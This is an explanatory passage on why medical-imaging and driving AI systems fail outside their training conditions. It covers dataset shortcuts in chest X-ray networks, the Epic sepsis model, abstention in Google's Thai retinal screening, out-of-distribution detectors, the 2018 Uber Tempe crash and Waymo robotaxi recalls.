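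### Familiar images with a changed meaning

The X-rays in these studies were mostly ordinary. Lungs in Indiana presumably look much like lungs in New York, and most Indiana patients probably have close matches in the training data in the features that matter for diagnosis. But the correlation between the disease and medically irrelevant features changed from one hospital to another.

One could still call the move to Indiana extrapolation, because no training image came from there and a network can recognise Indiana's images about 96 per cent of the time. Some of the lost accuracy may well come from that unfamiliar look, but the failure can occur without it. In the example, the network would label every healthy patient as sick even if hospital C's X-rays were indistinguishable from hospital A's.

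It is less clear whether the marker swap required extrapolation. The X-ray and the marker were both familiar, but that kind of marker was more common on COVID-19 images, so the network may rarely have seen it on an X-ray without the disease during training. The pneumonia data had many examples of every combination of hospital and diagnosis, including about 27,900 X-rays without pneumonia from Mount Sinai and 1,353 with it from NIH. The network learned how often each combination occurred, and those frequencies were correct for the two hospitals but wrong for Indiana.

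These failures are therefore poor evidence for step 3, the claim that networks fail on inputs outside the region the data cover. They show that a network can also fail on inputs well inside that region after a distribution shift. They fit step 4 better. Elton's L1 vertebra network was also using a shortcut, if he guessed right about its method.

The two explanations also lead to different remedies. Hasson and colleagues recommend sampling the world more densely, but Geirhos and colleagues point out that making a dataset bigger does not by itself remove shortcuts. In a million more X-rays from hospitals A and B, the marker would still predict the disease. The new data have to break the link between marker and disease, for example by having every hospital supply patients both with and without the disease. DeGrave and Janizek recommend this in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect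 COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. After auditing hundreds of networks, they found that performance depended heavily on the data and little on the architecture.

Much of the trouble could have been foreseen from a table of pneumonia rates by hospital, or a list of where the COVID-19 images came from. Either would have shown that the source predicted the label, though not which mark the network would use. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes a way to check a dataset in advance, using networks trained to respond only to one property, such as sharpness or contrast. These "detectives" could separate the COVID-19 images from the rest in COVIDx, an early public collection compiled by computer scientists, but not in three collections compiled by medical professionals. The method finds only shortcuts that someone has thought to look for.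 At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues noticed the reversed black and white only when they went through images by hand.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent networks sometimes perform almost as well at a new hospital. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* (2026) trained five networks on the MIMIC-CXR collection of chest X-rays and tested them on two others, the NIH collection and CheXpert. The AUC fell by 0.009 to 0.027. One network's AUC went from 0.793 on MIMIC-CXR to 0.783 on the NIH images.

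Other networks did far worse on CheXpert. *An Adaptive Deep Learning Framework for Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) describes several with AUCs above 0.84 on their own test images. A combination of three models reached only 0.650 on CheXpert, and for fluid around the lungs it scored 0.480, slightly worse than guessing. CheXpert's images can't be too hard for neural networks in general, since the MIMIC-CXR networks handled them. The collections also label findings by different rules, which may account for some of the drop.

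Results for other kinds of medical image vary as well:

- A network that assesses images of the larynx had an AUC of 0.89 at home, 0.85 on Greek patients and 0.88 on Spanish ones, according to *Multicenter Clinical Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Classification Model* (2026). Neither drop was statistically significant.
- *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) reviews six studies. A network that distinguished COVID-19 from influenza on CT scans went from 0.91 to 0.90, and a commercial system for prostate cancer from 0.95 to 0.91. A network for multiple sclerosis scored 0.836 at new sites, or 0.933 when its developers had added artificially generated images to its training.
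- In *NeuroPlast* (2026), a skin-cancer network trained on images from Vienna was right 81.7 per cent of the time at home and 65.2 per cent in Barcelona. The share of melanomas it caught fell from 45.2 to 18.6 per cent.

*NeuroPlast* also took a pneumonia network trained on children in Guangzhou and tested it on patients in Qatar and Bangladesh. Its accuracy fell from 97.9 to 79.5 per cent, and it wrongly flagged about 41 per cent of the normal X-rays. Its AUC there was still 0.949, so it mostly ranked sick patients above healthy ones, but its threshold for calling a patient sick was in the wrong place. A hospital with some labelled patients of its own can adjust that threshold.

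Averages can also hide large differences between diseases. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* (2026) reports an external test on 1,092 X-rays, done before a clinical trial. The AUC was 0.96 for a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and 0.81 for atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air. The system detected every collapsed lung but only 55 per cent of the atelectasis cases.

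Elton's "no hope" doesn't fit these mixed results. But teams that publish external tests may not be typical, so the studies don't show how often networks in everyday use stay accurate at other hospitals. A network can also do well on an external test by using a shortcut that exists everywhere. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that learned to spot the tube could score well at many hospitals and still miss untreated patients in the emergency department. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray almost perfectly at new hospitals. If men had COVID-19 more often than women at both the original and the new hospital, a network that used sex as a clue would score better on an external test.

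### Simpler models at new sites

Simpler models can also lose accuracy on new datasets, which suggests that brittleness doesn't come from the way neural networks fill in between examples. DeGrave and colleagues tried a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability, on a fixed set of image features. It also lost accuracy on the other dataset. *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification* (2026) tested two older methods, a support vector machine and a random forest, for detecting heart murmurs from sound recordings. Their AUCs were 0.670 and 0.690 on the original dataset but 0.305 and 0.324 on one outside dataset, where guessing would score about 0.5. A model that ranks patients this much worse than guessing has probably learned a relationship that is reversed in the new data.

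Simple models can also be underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict the pressure inside the eye from a person's genes. The models used different genetic markers that usually occur together, so they were almost equally accurate for new British participants. Their accuracy varied far more for participants the study classed as non-British, and a model's accuracy for British participants barely predicted its accuracy for this group.

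The most widely used example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a supplier of medical records software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The first version was a logistic regression. An external validation summarised in *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* (2026) found an AUC of 0.63, lower than earlier reports suggested. The model caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases, and only 12 per cent of its positive predictions were correct. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations.

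*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests several reasons, including one similar to the problem of ink marks around skin lesions. The model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, but doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection. The model's simple form did not prevent it from using a bad predictor, though it might have made the predictor easier to spot if Epic had not kept the model proprietary.

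Epic's second version, released in 2022, combines many decision trees. Wong and colleagues compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The AUC of the first ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and that of the second from 0.82 to 0.92. The more complex second version did better at every site, but each health system had first adjusted it using records of its own past patients. This gave it an advantage, and the results don't show how it would do at a hospital that had supplied no data.

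The adjusted model still needed different alert thresholds in different places. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. Michigan would have missed more cases if it had used Emory's threshold. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version of the model in August 2025.

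## Retinal screening in Thailand and systems that decline unfamiliar inputs

The chest X-ray networks scored every image, even those that barely resembled their training data. Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease could decline to answer, which engineers call abstention. When Google tried the system in Thai clinics, it declined so often that the refusals themselves became a problem.

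Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness if nobody catches it early. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), Thailand had about 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists, and its health ministry aimed to screen 60 per cent of people with diabetes each year.

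*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how screening worked before the system arrived. Nurses photographed patients' retinas and sent the pictures to a specialist, who usually worked elsewhere. Most nurses felt able to spot an abnormal retina but not to judge how serious the disease was. They emailed normal-looking images in batches covering several weeks, and the specialist typically replied one to two weeks later. A patient could wait up to ten weeks for a result. Google's network could identify the disease with more than 90 per cent accuracy and, in principle, give a result in less than ten minutes. Some nurses also hoped its results would support their own readings, which doctors tended to dismiss.

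### Refusals in the clinic

Google trained the network on high-quality photographs and designed the system to reject any photograph below a certain quality. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that blurs and dark areas can hide the anatomy needed for a definite result. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

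Patients whose images the system rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated at having to refer patients whose eyes looked healthy to them, and sometimes wasted time retaking or editing photographs. Slow internet connections added to the delays because the system had to upload each image. One nurse described screening only ten patients in the first two hours of a day, with people waiting since six in the morning.

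The team then had an eye specialist review each rejected image along with the patient's medical records, so patients no longer automatically had to make a trip after a rejection.

How often a system should decline depends on how much harm a refusal does compared with a wrong answer. If a wrong answer does 50 times as much harm as an unnecessary referral, declining is better whenever the chance of a wrong answer is above 1 in 50, or 2 per cent. If a remote review cuts the harm of a refusal to a fifth, the threshold falls to 0.4 per cent, and the system should decline more cases.

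The Thai system avoided extrapolation errors by rejecting photographs that would have required it to extrapolate. But ordinary photographs in the clinics were worse than Google had planned for, and a few visits beforehand would have shown how dim the rooms were. The label "ungradable" covered two kinds of photograph. Some were probably just unfamiliar, and training on more like them would have helped. Others did not show the relevant part of the retina, which more training could not fix.

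### Accuracy and the later programme

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports the system's accuracy on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. Regional retina specialists checked every image as a safeguard, and a separate panel of specialists decided the correct diagnosis. The system caught 91.4 per cent of patients with sight-threatening disease, while the regional specialists caught 84.8 per cent. Both correctly cleared about 95 per cent of patients without it.

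The programme referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5 per cent. This figure combines patients with signs of disease, poor vision and ungradable images, so it doesn't show how many had to travel only because of an ungradable image.

The study is good evidence that a network can match specialists in ordinary clinics, but weaker evidence that patients benefit. In their commentary *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (2022), Yuan and Lee called advantages such as better attendance at follow-up appointments "implied but unproven", and added that a referral achieves little if no specialist is available. A trial in Tanzania has since provided some of the missing evidence. People who received AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend a specialist follow-up, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes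 access sight-saving eye care* (2026).

Google licensed the model to companies in India and Thailand in October 2024. The companies aim to provide 6 million free screenings over ten years (Google, *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings*), including about 1 million in Thailand (Wang, 2025, *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings*). By March 2026, partners in India, Thailand and Australia had used the model for more than 1 million screenings (Hassidim and Chou, 2026, *Google Research at The Check Up*). In November 2026, the Thai health ministry signed an agreement with the drug company Bayer to expand retinal screening from 2 million people to 4 million with the help of AI, according to the Thai news site Sanook (2026). That plan may involve a different system.

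### Elton's warning light

A quality check catches only one kind of unsuitable input. A sharp, well-lit photograph of an eye disease missing from the training data would pass it. The warning light that Elton proposed should alert the user to any input outside the range where the model predicts well. Chemists who predict a molecule's properties from its structure call this range the applicability domain and have several methods for finding it. Elton thought it remarkable that so few other fields had adopted these methods.

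As an illustration, Elton suggested computing the convex hull of the training inputs and raising an alert for any new input outside it. With whole images, nearly every input would raise an alert, because practically every new photograph lies outside the hull. Elton therefore recommended first reducing each input to fewer numbers, but then the rate of alerts depends heavily on how many numbers remain. With the ImageNet features that Balestriero and colleagues tested, going from ten features to 30 would have raised the share of test photographs that set off an alert from 10 to 99 per cent. All the photographs came from the same collection as the training images, so none warranted an alert.

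### What detectors measure

Most out-of-distribution detectors, the components that estimate whether an input is unlike the training data, use other signals. The cheapest is the network's own confidence. A classifier's last layer gives each class a score z, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of class i = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …)

If "diseased" scores 2 and "healthy" scores 0, the probabilities are 88 and 12 per cent. The system answers if the highest probability exceeds a threshold, such as 80 per cent, and otherwise declines. A variant uses entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread across the classes.

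Engineers can also train several networks, together called an ensemble, on the same data from different random starting weights and compare their answers. Training pushes the networks towards the same answers on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones, so a wide spread of answers suggests that the input is unfamiliar. Training five networks takes about five times as much computing as training one. Elton mentions a substitute that takes less computing, which is to run a single network repeatedly, switching off a random selection of its units each time, and see how much the answers vary.

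To build a distance-based detector, an engineer passes every training image through the network and stores the values from one of the last inner layers, perhaps 512 numbers per image. The detector then calculates how far a new image's numbers are from the nearest stored set, or from the centre of the nearest class. To set the distance above which an image is flagged, the engineer measures the same distance for familiar images held back from training and picks a value that, say, 95 per cent of them fall below. The detector will then wrongly flag about 5 per cent of familiar images.

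### High confidence far from the data

A confidence threshold works only if confidence falls as inputs become less familiar, but in a ReLU network it can rise instead. Rocha and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Hein and colleagues, who showed that such a network's confidence can get arbitrarily close to 100 per cent far from the data. This happens because the last straight piece of the network's function continues forever. Suppose that, beyond the edge of the data, the score for "diseased" at input x exceeds the score for "healthy" by 2x. The network's confidence in "diseased" is then 88 per cent at x = 1, 99.8 per cent at x = 3, and about two parts in a billion short of 100 per cent at x = 10.

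Pixel values have a fixed range, which limits how far a photograph can be from the training data, but a number in a patient's record can be much further away. For example, laboratories report blood glucose in two units, and the value in one is 18 times the value in the other. A clinic that used the wrong unit could give the network an input far outside its training range and get a very confident answer.

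Kang and colleagues found that predictions tend to drift towards a constant when photographs are unfamiliar. This lowers confidence if the classes are about equally common, but not if one class dominates. In the NIH chest X-rays, 1.2 per cent showed pneumonia. If a classifier trained on them gave predictions that drifted all the way to the constant, it would give a 98.8 per cent probability of no pneumonia, well above most confidence thresholds.

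Ensembles can also mislead, because similar networks tend to continue a curve in similar ways. In the earlier parabola example, the ReLU networks all predicted values between 44 and 51 at x = 10, where the true value is 100.

### Distant questions with a definite answer

Distance-based detectors treat every input far from the training data as doubtful, but the data sometimes determine the correct answer even for a distant input. Suppose the training inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 5, and each correct answer equals its input. The formulas x and x + sin(πx) both fit, because the sine is zero at every whole number. If these are the only candidates, the answer at 100 must be 100, since both formulas give that value. At 2.5, in the middle of the data, one formula gives 2.5 and the other gives 3.5, so the data don't determine the answer.

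Rocha and colleagues tested detectors on questions far from the training data, using a circular wave pattern whose ripples get closer together away from the centre. Their formula-searching program recovered the exact rule and identified 56.3 per cent of these questions as definitely answerable from the training data. Ensembles of networks gave wrong answers to the answerable questions with high confidence. Distance-based measures rated the answerable questions as the most uncertain, so a system that used them to decide when to abstain would have declined the questions that the data could answer.

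Rocha and colleagues' experiment doesn't support their broad conclusion that only a system committed to an exact rule has a reliable internal sign of when it is right. The distance measures were backwards about which questions the data settle, but the networks got those questions wrong, so anyone relying on the networks would have been better off if they had refused to answer. In the image networks that Bonnasse-Gahot studied, distance from the training images was a useful predictor of errors. A hospital also can't use an exact rule for retinal photographs, because nobody has a formula for what a diseased retina looks like.

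### Tests on medical data

Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, developed a method that also indicates which part of the input makes a prediction uncertain. A network condenses the input into a few features and makes its prediction from them. A second component, called a decoder, tries to rebuild the original input from the same features. The decoder learns to do this on the training data, so it should do badly on unfamiliar inputs. The method then calculates

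uncertainty = w₁|x₁ − x̂₁| + w₂|x₂ − x̂₂| + …

where x₁ is the first value in the input, x̂₁ is the rebuilt version, and w₁ is that value's importance to the prediction. The weights add up to 1.

In one example, the model wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man. The uncertainty was 0.916, and 0.48 of it came from the entry "smoker: yes". An oncologist commented that this entry was insufficient without information on how much the man smoked.

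The team compared their method with seven others on patient records for lung and colorectal cancer and on images of retinas and blood cells. For the retinal network, the unfamiliar inputs included scans from another collection, scans of conditions missing from its training data, and chest X-rays. Chest X-rays are an easy test, since a clinic is unlikely to send one to a retinal network. Across the tests, the new method separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs 11 to 97 per cent better than ensembles did.

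Ensembles compared poorly with the new method, at least on the patient records. For colorectal cancer, their uncertainty tended, if anything, to be lower where the error was larger. Entropy, calculated from the network's confidence, did much better than ensembles. On lung cancer, the AUC for telling wrong predictions from right ones was 0.835 for the new method and 0.814 for entropy, a small difference given how much the scores varied. On colorectal cancer, both scored 0.812. Among the colorectal predictions that each method rated most certain, 1.6 per cent were wrong with the new method and none with entropy, although the new method did better on this measure for lung cancer.

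The new method may therefore be more useful for showing where the uncertainty comes from. When Wang and colleagues also tested it with medical experts, the explanations increased their confidence in correct predictions and reduced it in incorrect ones, compared with an uncertainty score alone.

Developers have also tried abstention in screening programmes. *Deep-learning model achieved high diagnostic performance for diabetic macular edema detection* (Cheng, 2026) describes a network that checks three-dimensional scans for swelling in the central retina. The network was more than 90 per cent accurate in a real screening programme and flagged uncertain cases for specialist review.

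### When most alerts are wrong

A detector can score well in tests and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 patient in 100 is unlike the training data, and a detector flags 90 per cent of them but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. Among 10,000 patients, 100 are unfamiliar and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar patients. So 495 of the 585 alerts, about 85 per cent, are false.

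Even if the detector caught every unfamiliar patient, 83 per cent of its alerts would still be wrong. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.5 per cent of familiar patients and still caught 90 per cent of unfamiliar ones, about 35 per cent of its alerts would be wrong. But a stricter limit for flagging patients usually makes the detector miss more unfamiliar ones.

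The original detector is more useful when something changes for many patients at once. Suppose a clinic starts using a new camera for 2,000 of its 10,000 patients, and all the images from that camera are unfamiliar. The detector flags 1,800 of these patients and 400 of the other 8,000, so only 18 per cent of its alerts are false. The share of patients flagged also rises from about 6 to 22 per cent. An engineer who tracks this share could notice the change quickly, even though a nurse looking at a single alert could not tell whether it was false.

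### Errors on ordinary-looking images

Detectors have a good chance of catching a photograph from an untested type of camera, or an X-ray with black and white reversed. A simple check on the range of ages is enough to catch a patient decades older than anyone in the training data. Disagreement between networks can also reveal some cases of underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks for diabetic eye disease. The networks varied more in accuracy on images from a new type of camera, so they must have disagreed on some of those images. An engineer could have seen this disagreement without knowing the correct diagnoses.

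Shortcuts are much harder to catch. In the earlier example, hospital C used the same style of X-ray marker as hospital A, where 90 per cent of patients had pneumonia. C's images could look just like A's, so a distance-based detector would classify them as familiar. A network relying on the marker would be about 90 per cent confident that each of C's patients was sick, just as it was at A. Several such networks would agree, because the marker was the best predictor in the training data for all of them. Checks based on distance, confidence or disagreement between networks would therefore raise no alert, although the network would be wrong about most of C's patients. These checks can't replace external validation, which would have exposed the error by comparing the network's answers with C's diagnoses.

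Moving the pneumonia network to Indiana would have caused a different problem. A network could easily recognise Indiana's X-rays, so a sensitive detector might have flagged nearly every patient there. The flags would have been a reasonable warning about using the network there, but they would not have helped a doctor decide which diagnoses to doubt.

A correct alert helps only if there is something safe to do next. A Thai nurse can send a doubtful photograph to a specialist and wait for a reply. A robotaxi can sometimes stop and call for help, but a car travelling at speed may have to brake or steer before anyone can respond.

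## The Uber test-car crash in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. No self-driving car had killed a pedestrian before, according to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022).

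The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, gives a second-by-second account of the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The account points mostly to causes other than the one in Elton's argument, although the crash fits that argument at first sight because the software failed to recognise something unusual.

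The road was dry and had street lighting, and the car was traveling at about 45 mph, the speed limit. Herzberg was crossing from the median, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk, where signs prohibited crossing. She had taken methamphetamine, which may have affected her judgment.

### The last six seconds

The car carried radars, cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The software classified each object they detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted the object's path and planned the car's path to avoid the object.

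| Seconds before impact | Class given to Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
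| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its way |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian on the right. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency for the first time. It still did not brake, because Uber was worried about violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms and had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking, with no warning to the operator.

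After the pause, the software could no longer prevent the collision within the braking limits Uber had set. Uber had designed it to sound an alert and slow the car gradually in that situation, rather than brake hard to soften the impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

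### Why the predicted path stayed wrong

The sensors tracked Herzberg for the 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal that depended on its class. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classified as "other", so it treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. It also assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from the person's movement if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, but it never classified Herzberg as one.

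Whenever the software reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it therefore had only one position for her, which is not enough to calculate a speed or a direction.

By a rough calculation, extending a straight line through two of the discarded positions would have been enough to predict the collision in time. Herzberg was about 10 feet from the median 5.6 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left lane, which began about 20 feet from the median, going by the road widths in the NTSB report. She was therefore covering about 6 feet a second, and at that pace she would be about 43 feet from the median when the car arrived, inside the car's lane, which ran from about 33 to 47 feet. At 3.9 seconds the car was still 243 feet away, and it needed only about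 140 feet to stop, even within Uber's braking limits.

The software mispredicted Herzberg's path even when it kept the history of her positions. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the class stayed at "bicycle" and the history was retained, but the software kept predicting a path along the left lane while she moved about 6 feet sideways. The assumption that bicycles follow lanes apparently outweighed the evidence that this one was crossing them.

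### How much of this was extrapolation

The classifier had presumably learned from examples, and few of them may have shown a side view of a person walking beside a bicycle. If so, Herzberg was an out-of-distribution input, and the classifier's switching between classes supports step 3 of Elton's argument. This is a guess, because the NTSB describes the classifier's outputs but not its training examples. The agency links the failure to classify her as a pedestrian to the lack of a crosswalk. The classifier may have used crosswalks as a shortcut for recognising pedestrians, or a programmer may have written a rule that restricted the pedestrian class to crosswalks.

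Either way, the wrong class didn't have to lead to a crash, because a driver can brake for something moving into the lane without knowing what it is. Uber's rules made the class matter far more than it should have. The repeated changes of class could also have served as the warning that Elton wanted, since they are a sign that the classification is uncertain. The software could have slowed the car until the class settled.

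The crash complicates Marcus's proposal to combine networks with symbolic rules, because Uber's software already had written rules, and they failed in a situation the programmers had left out. Marcus's rule, "don't run into big things", would have helped, but Uber's version exempted unidentified objects that were not yet in the car's path.

Uber later rewrote the rules so that the software kept an object's history when its class changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and no longer paused before emergency braking. When Uber ran the new software on the data from the crash, it braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. But it also classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, so the simulation doesn't show whether the new rules would have been enough without a better classifier.

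The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but Uber's management chose to have it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the Volvo's brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its system on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got similar results on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on the brakes so that both systems could run together.

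The one-second pause probably mattered less than switching off the Volvo system. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so by a rough calculation, starting to brake 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed only from 39 mph to somewhere above 30.

Uber could have foreseen the danger. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber used motorised dummies to train its operators for such crossings, but it had not prepared its software for them. The crash is therefore much stronger evidence about the design of the rules and the testing programme than about interpolation.

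### The operator

Uber relied on Vasquez to act when the software could not. Video from inside the car shows that she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. An account in her name was streaming a television show throughout the trip. On the first lap of the route, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the road where the crash later happened. On the second lap, she looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin responding in time to prevent the crash.

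Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. People monitor a system less carefully because it rarely fails, which the NTSB calls automation complacency. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Research in aviation, shipping and industrial control led the agency to conclude that people "are very poor at" monitoring automated systems. The better the automation, the more likely a person is to miss its failures, so improving a test car can make its safety driver less useful.

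Several warnings preceded the crash. Wired reports that in 2013 Google asked employees to supervise self-driving cars on their way to work. They typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and slept, and Google ended the experiment within weeks. Uber originally put two people in each car but switched to one in the autumn of 2017. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. Five days before the crash, a manager in its self-driving truck division urged executives to restore the second operator.

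The NTSB nevertheless named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's light regulation. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, argues that blaming Vasquez contradicts the agency's own analysis of how badly people supervise automation. The criticism is partly fair, since Uber could have predicted that some operator would stop watching. But streaming a television show is more than a lapse of attention, and Vasquez knew that Uber banned phones.

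The courts dealt only with Vasquez. In March 2019, a county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and gave no further reasons, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, but in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death*, 2023). Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

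### Records from staged and end-to-end systems

Investigators could reconstruct the software's part in the crash because it worked in stages, which produced a class, a predicted path and a plan that a person could read. Uber supplied this data along with a playback of the sensor readings, and the NTSB used them to build its timeline. The timeline is a mechanistic explanation of the crash in Elton's sense, but only down to the level of the classifier's output. It shows what followed when the class changed from "vehicle" to "other", but not why the classifier changed it. That was enough for this crash, because most of the problems were in how the software used the classes.

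Some developers have since replaced the stages with a single network trained end to end, from camera images to steering and braking. Tesla is the best-known example. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that Tesla had used an explicit, modular approach "because it was so much easier to debug" but had found human values too hard to write down as code (Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*). Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports Tesla's argument that a network can instead learn subtle value judgments from real driving.

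The Tempe crash supports both the case for end-to-end networks and the concern that they are hard to investigate. Uber's programmers left an ordinary human behaviour, crossing the road away from a crosswalk, out of their rules. An end-to-end network would not have had to give Herzberg a single label and then discard the record of where she had been. But if such a network had hit her, its basic record would have been images, steering commands and a huge number of intermediate values with no obvious meaning. Investigators could still have replayed the scene with the bicycle removed or a crosswalk added, for example, to see when the car braked. DeGrave and colleagues tested X-ray networks in a similar way by swapping the markers. Such tests can identify what the network responded to, but investigators have to think of the right changes to try.

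Developers and researchers now offer several partial substitutes for the old records. Waymo, which runs driverless robotaxis, trains its system end to end but keeps some readable intermediate outputs, including objects, their attributes and the road layout (Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025)). Its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026)). Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so, but its design does preserve information similar to that in the columns of the Tempe timeline.

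Waymo also relies on evaluating its driving system before and during use. Waymo (2026) argues that AI is only as effective as the governance that evaluates it, and the company has built a simulator and a "Critic" to accompany the system. But all three run on the same underlying model, so the Critic may fail in some of the same situations as the driving system.

Others add explanations to an existing network. The robotaxi developer Motional worked with researchers at MIT on the Concept-Wrapper Network, which translates a driving network's internal values into concepts a person can understand. In tests on a real car, the explanations helped the human driver better understand how the car would behave. They might have helped someone in Vasquez's position, but only if she was looking. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) instead builds interpretability into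 the driving network itself. It reports fewer infractions and more completed routes than the leading systems on a public driving simulator. Readable decisions therefore need not reduce performance there, though a simulator is a limited test of how a network will behave on unfamiliar real streets.

A readable output is useful to investigators only if the car's behaviour depends on it. Uber's planner acted on the classes and predicted paths in the log. In Waymo's system, the components also exchange learned values that have no names, so a log of objects could look correct even if a value missing from it caused the car to swerve. Investigators could test whether the car relies on a logged output, such as an object's position, by changing it and checking whether the planned path changes.

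## Waymo's robotaxis in unusual road situations, 2025–2026

Unlike Uber's test car, Waymo's robotaxis have no operator at the wheel who can take over, so the software must either handle whatever happens on the road or bring the car to a safe stop. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, reports that its cars have far fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers. But between December 2025 and November 2026, it filed five safety recalls over situations its cars had handled badly.

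In a robotaxi recall, the company reports a defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety, and then changes the software or restricts where the cars drive. The cars usually don't have to go back to a garage.

| Recall filed | What the cars did | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Drove on while a school bus still had its stop signals out | 3,067 | Software update, completed 17 November 2025 |
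| 6 May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for floodwater on faster roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive, with a final remedy to follow |
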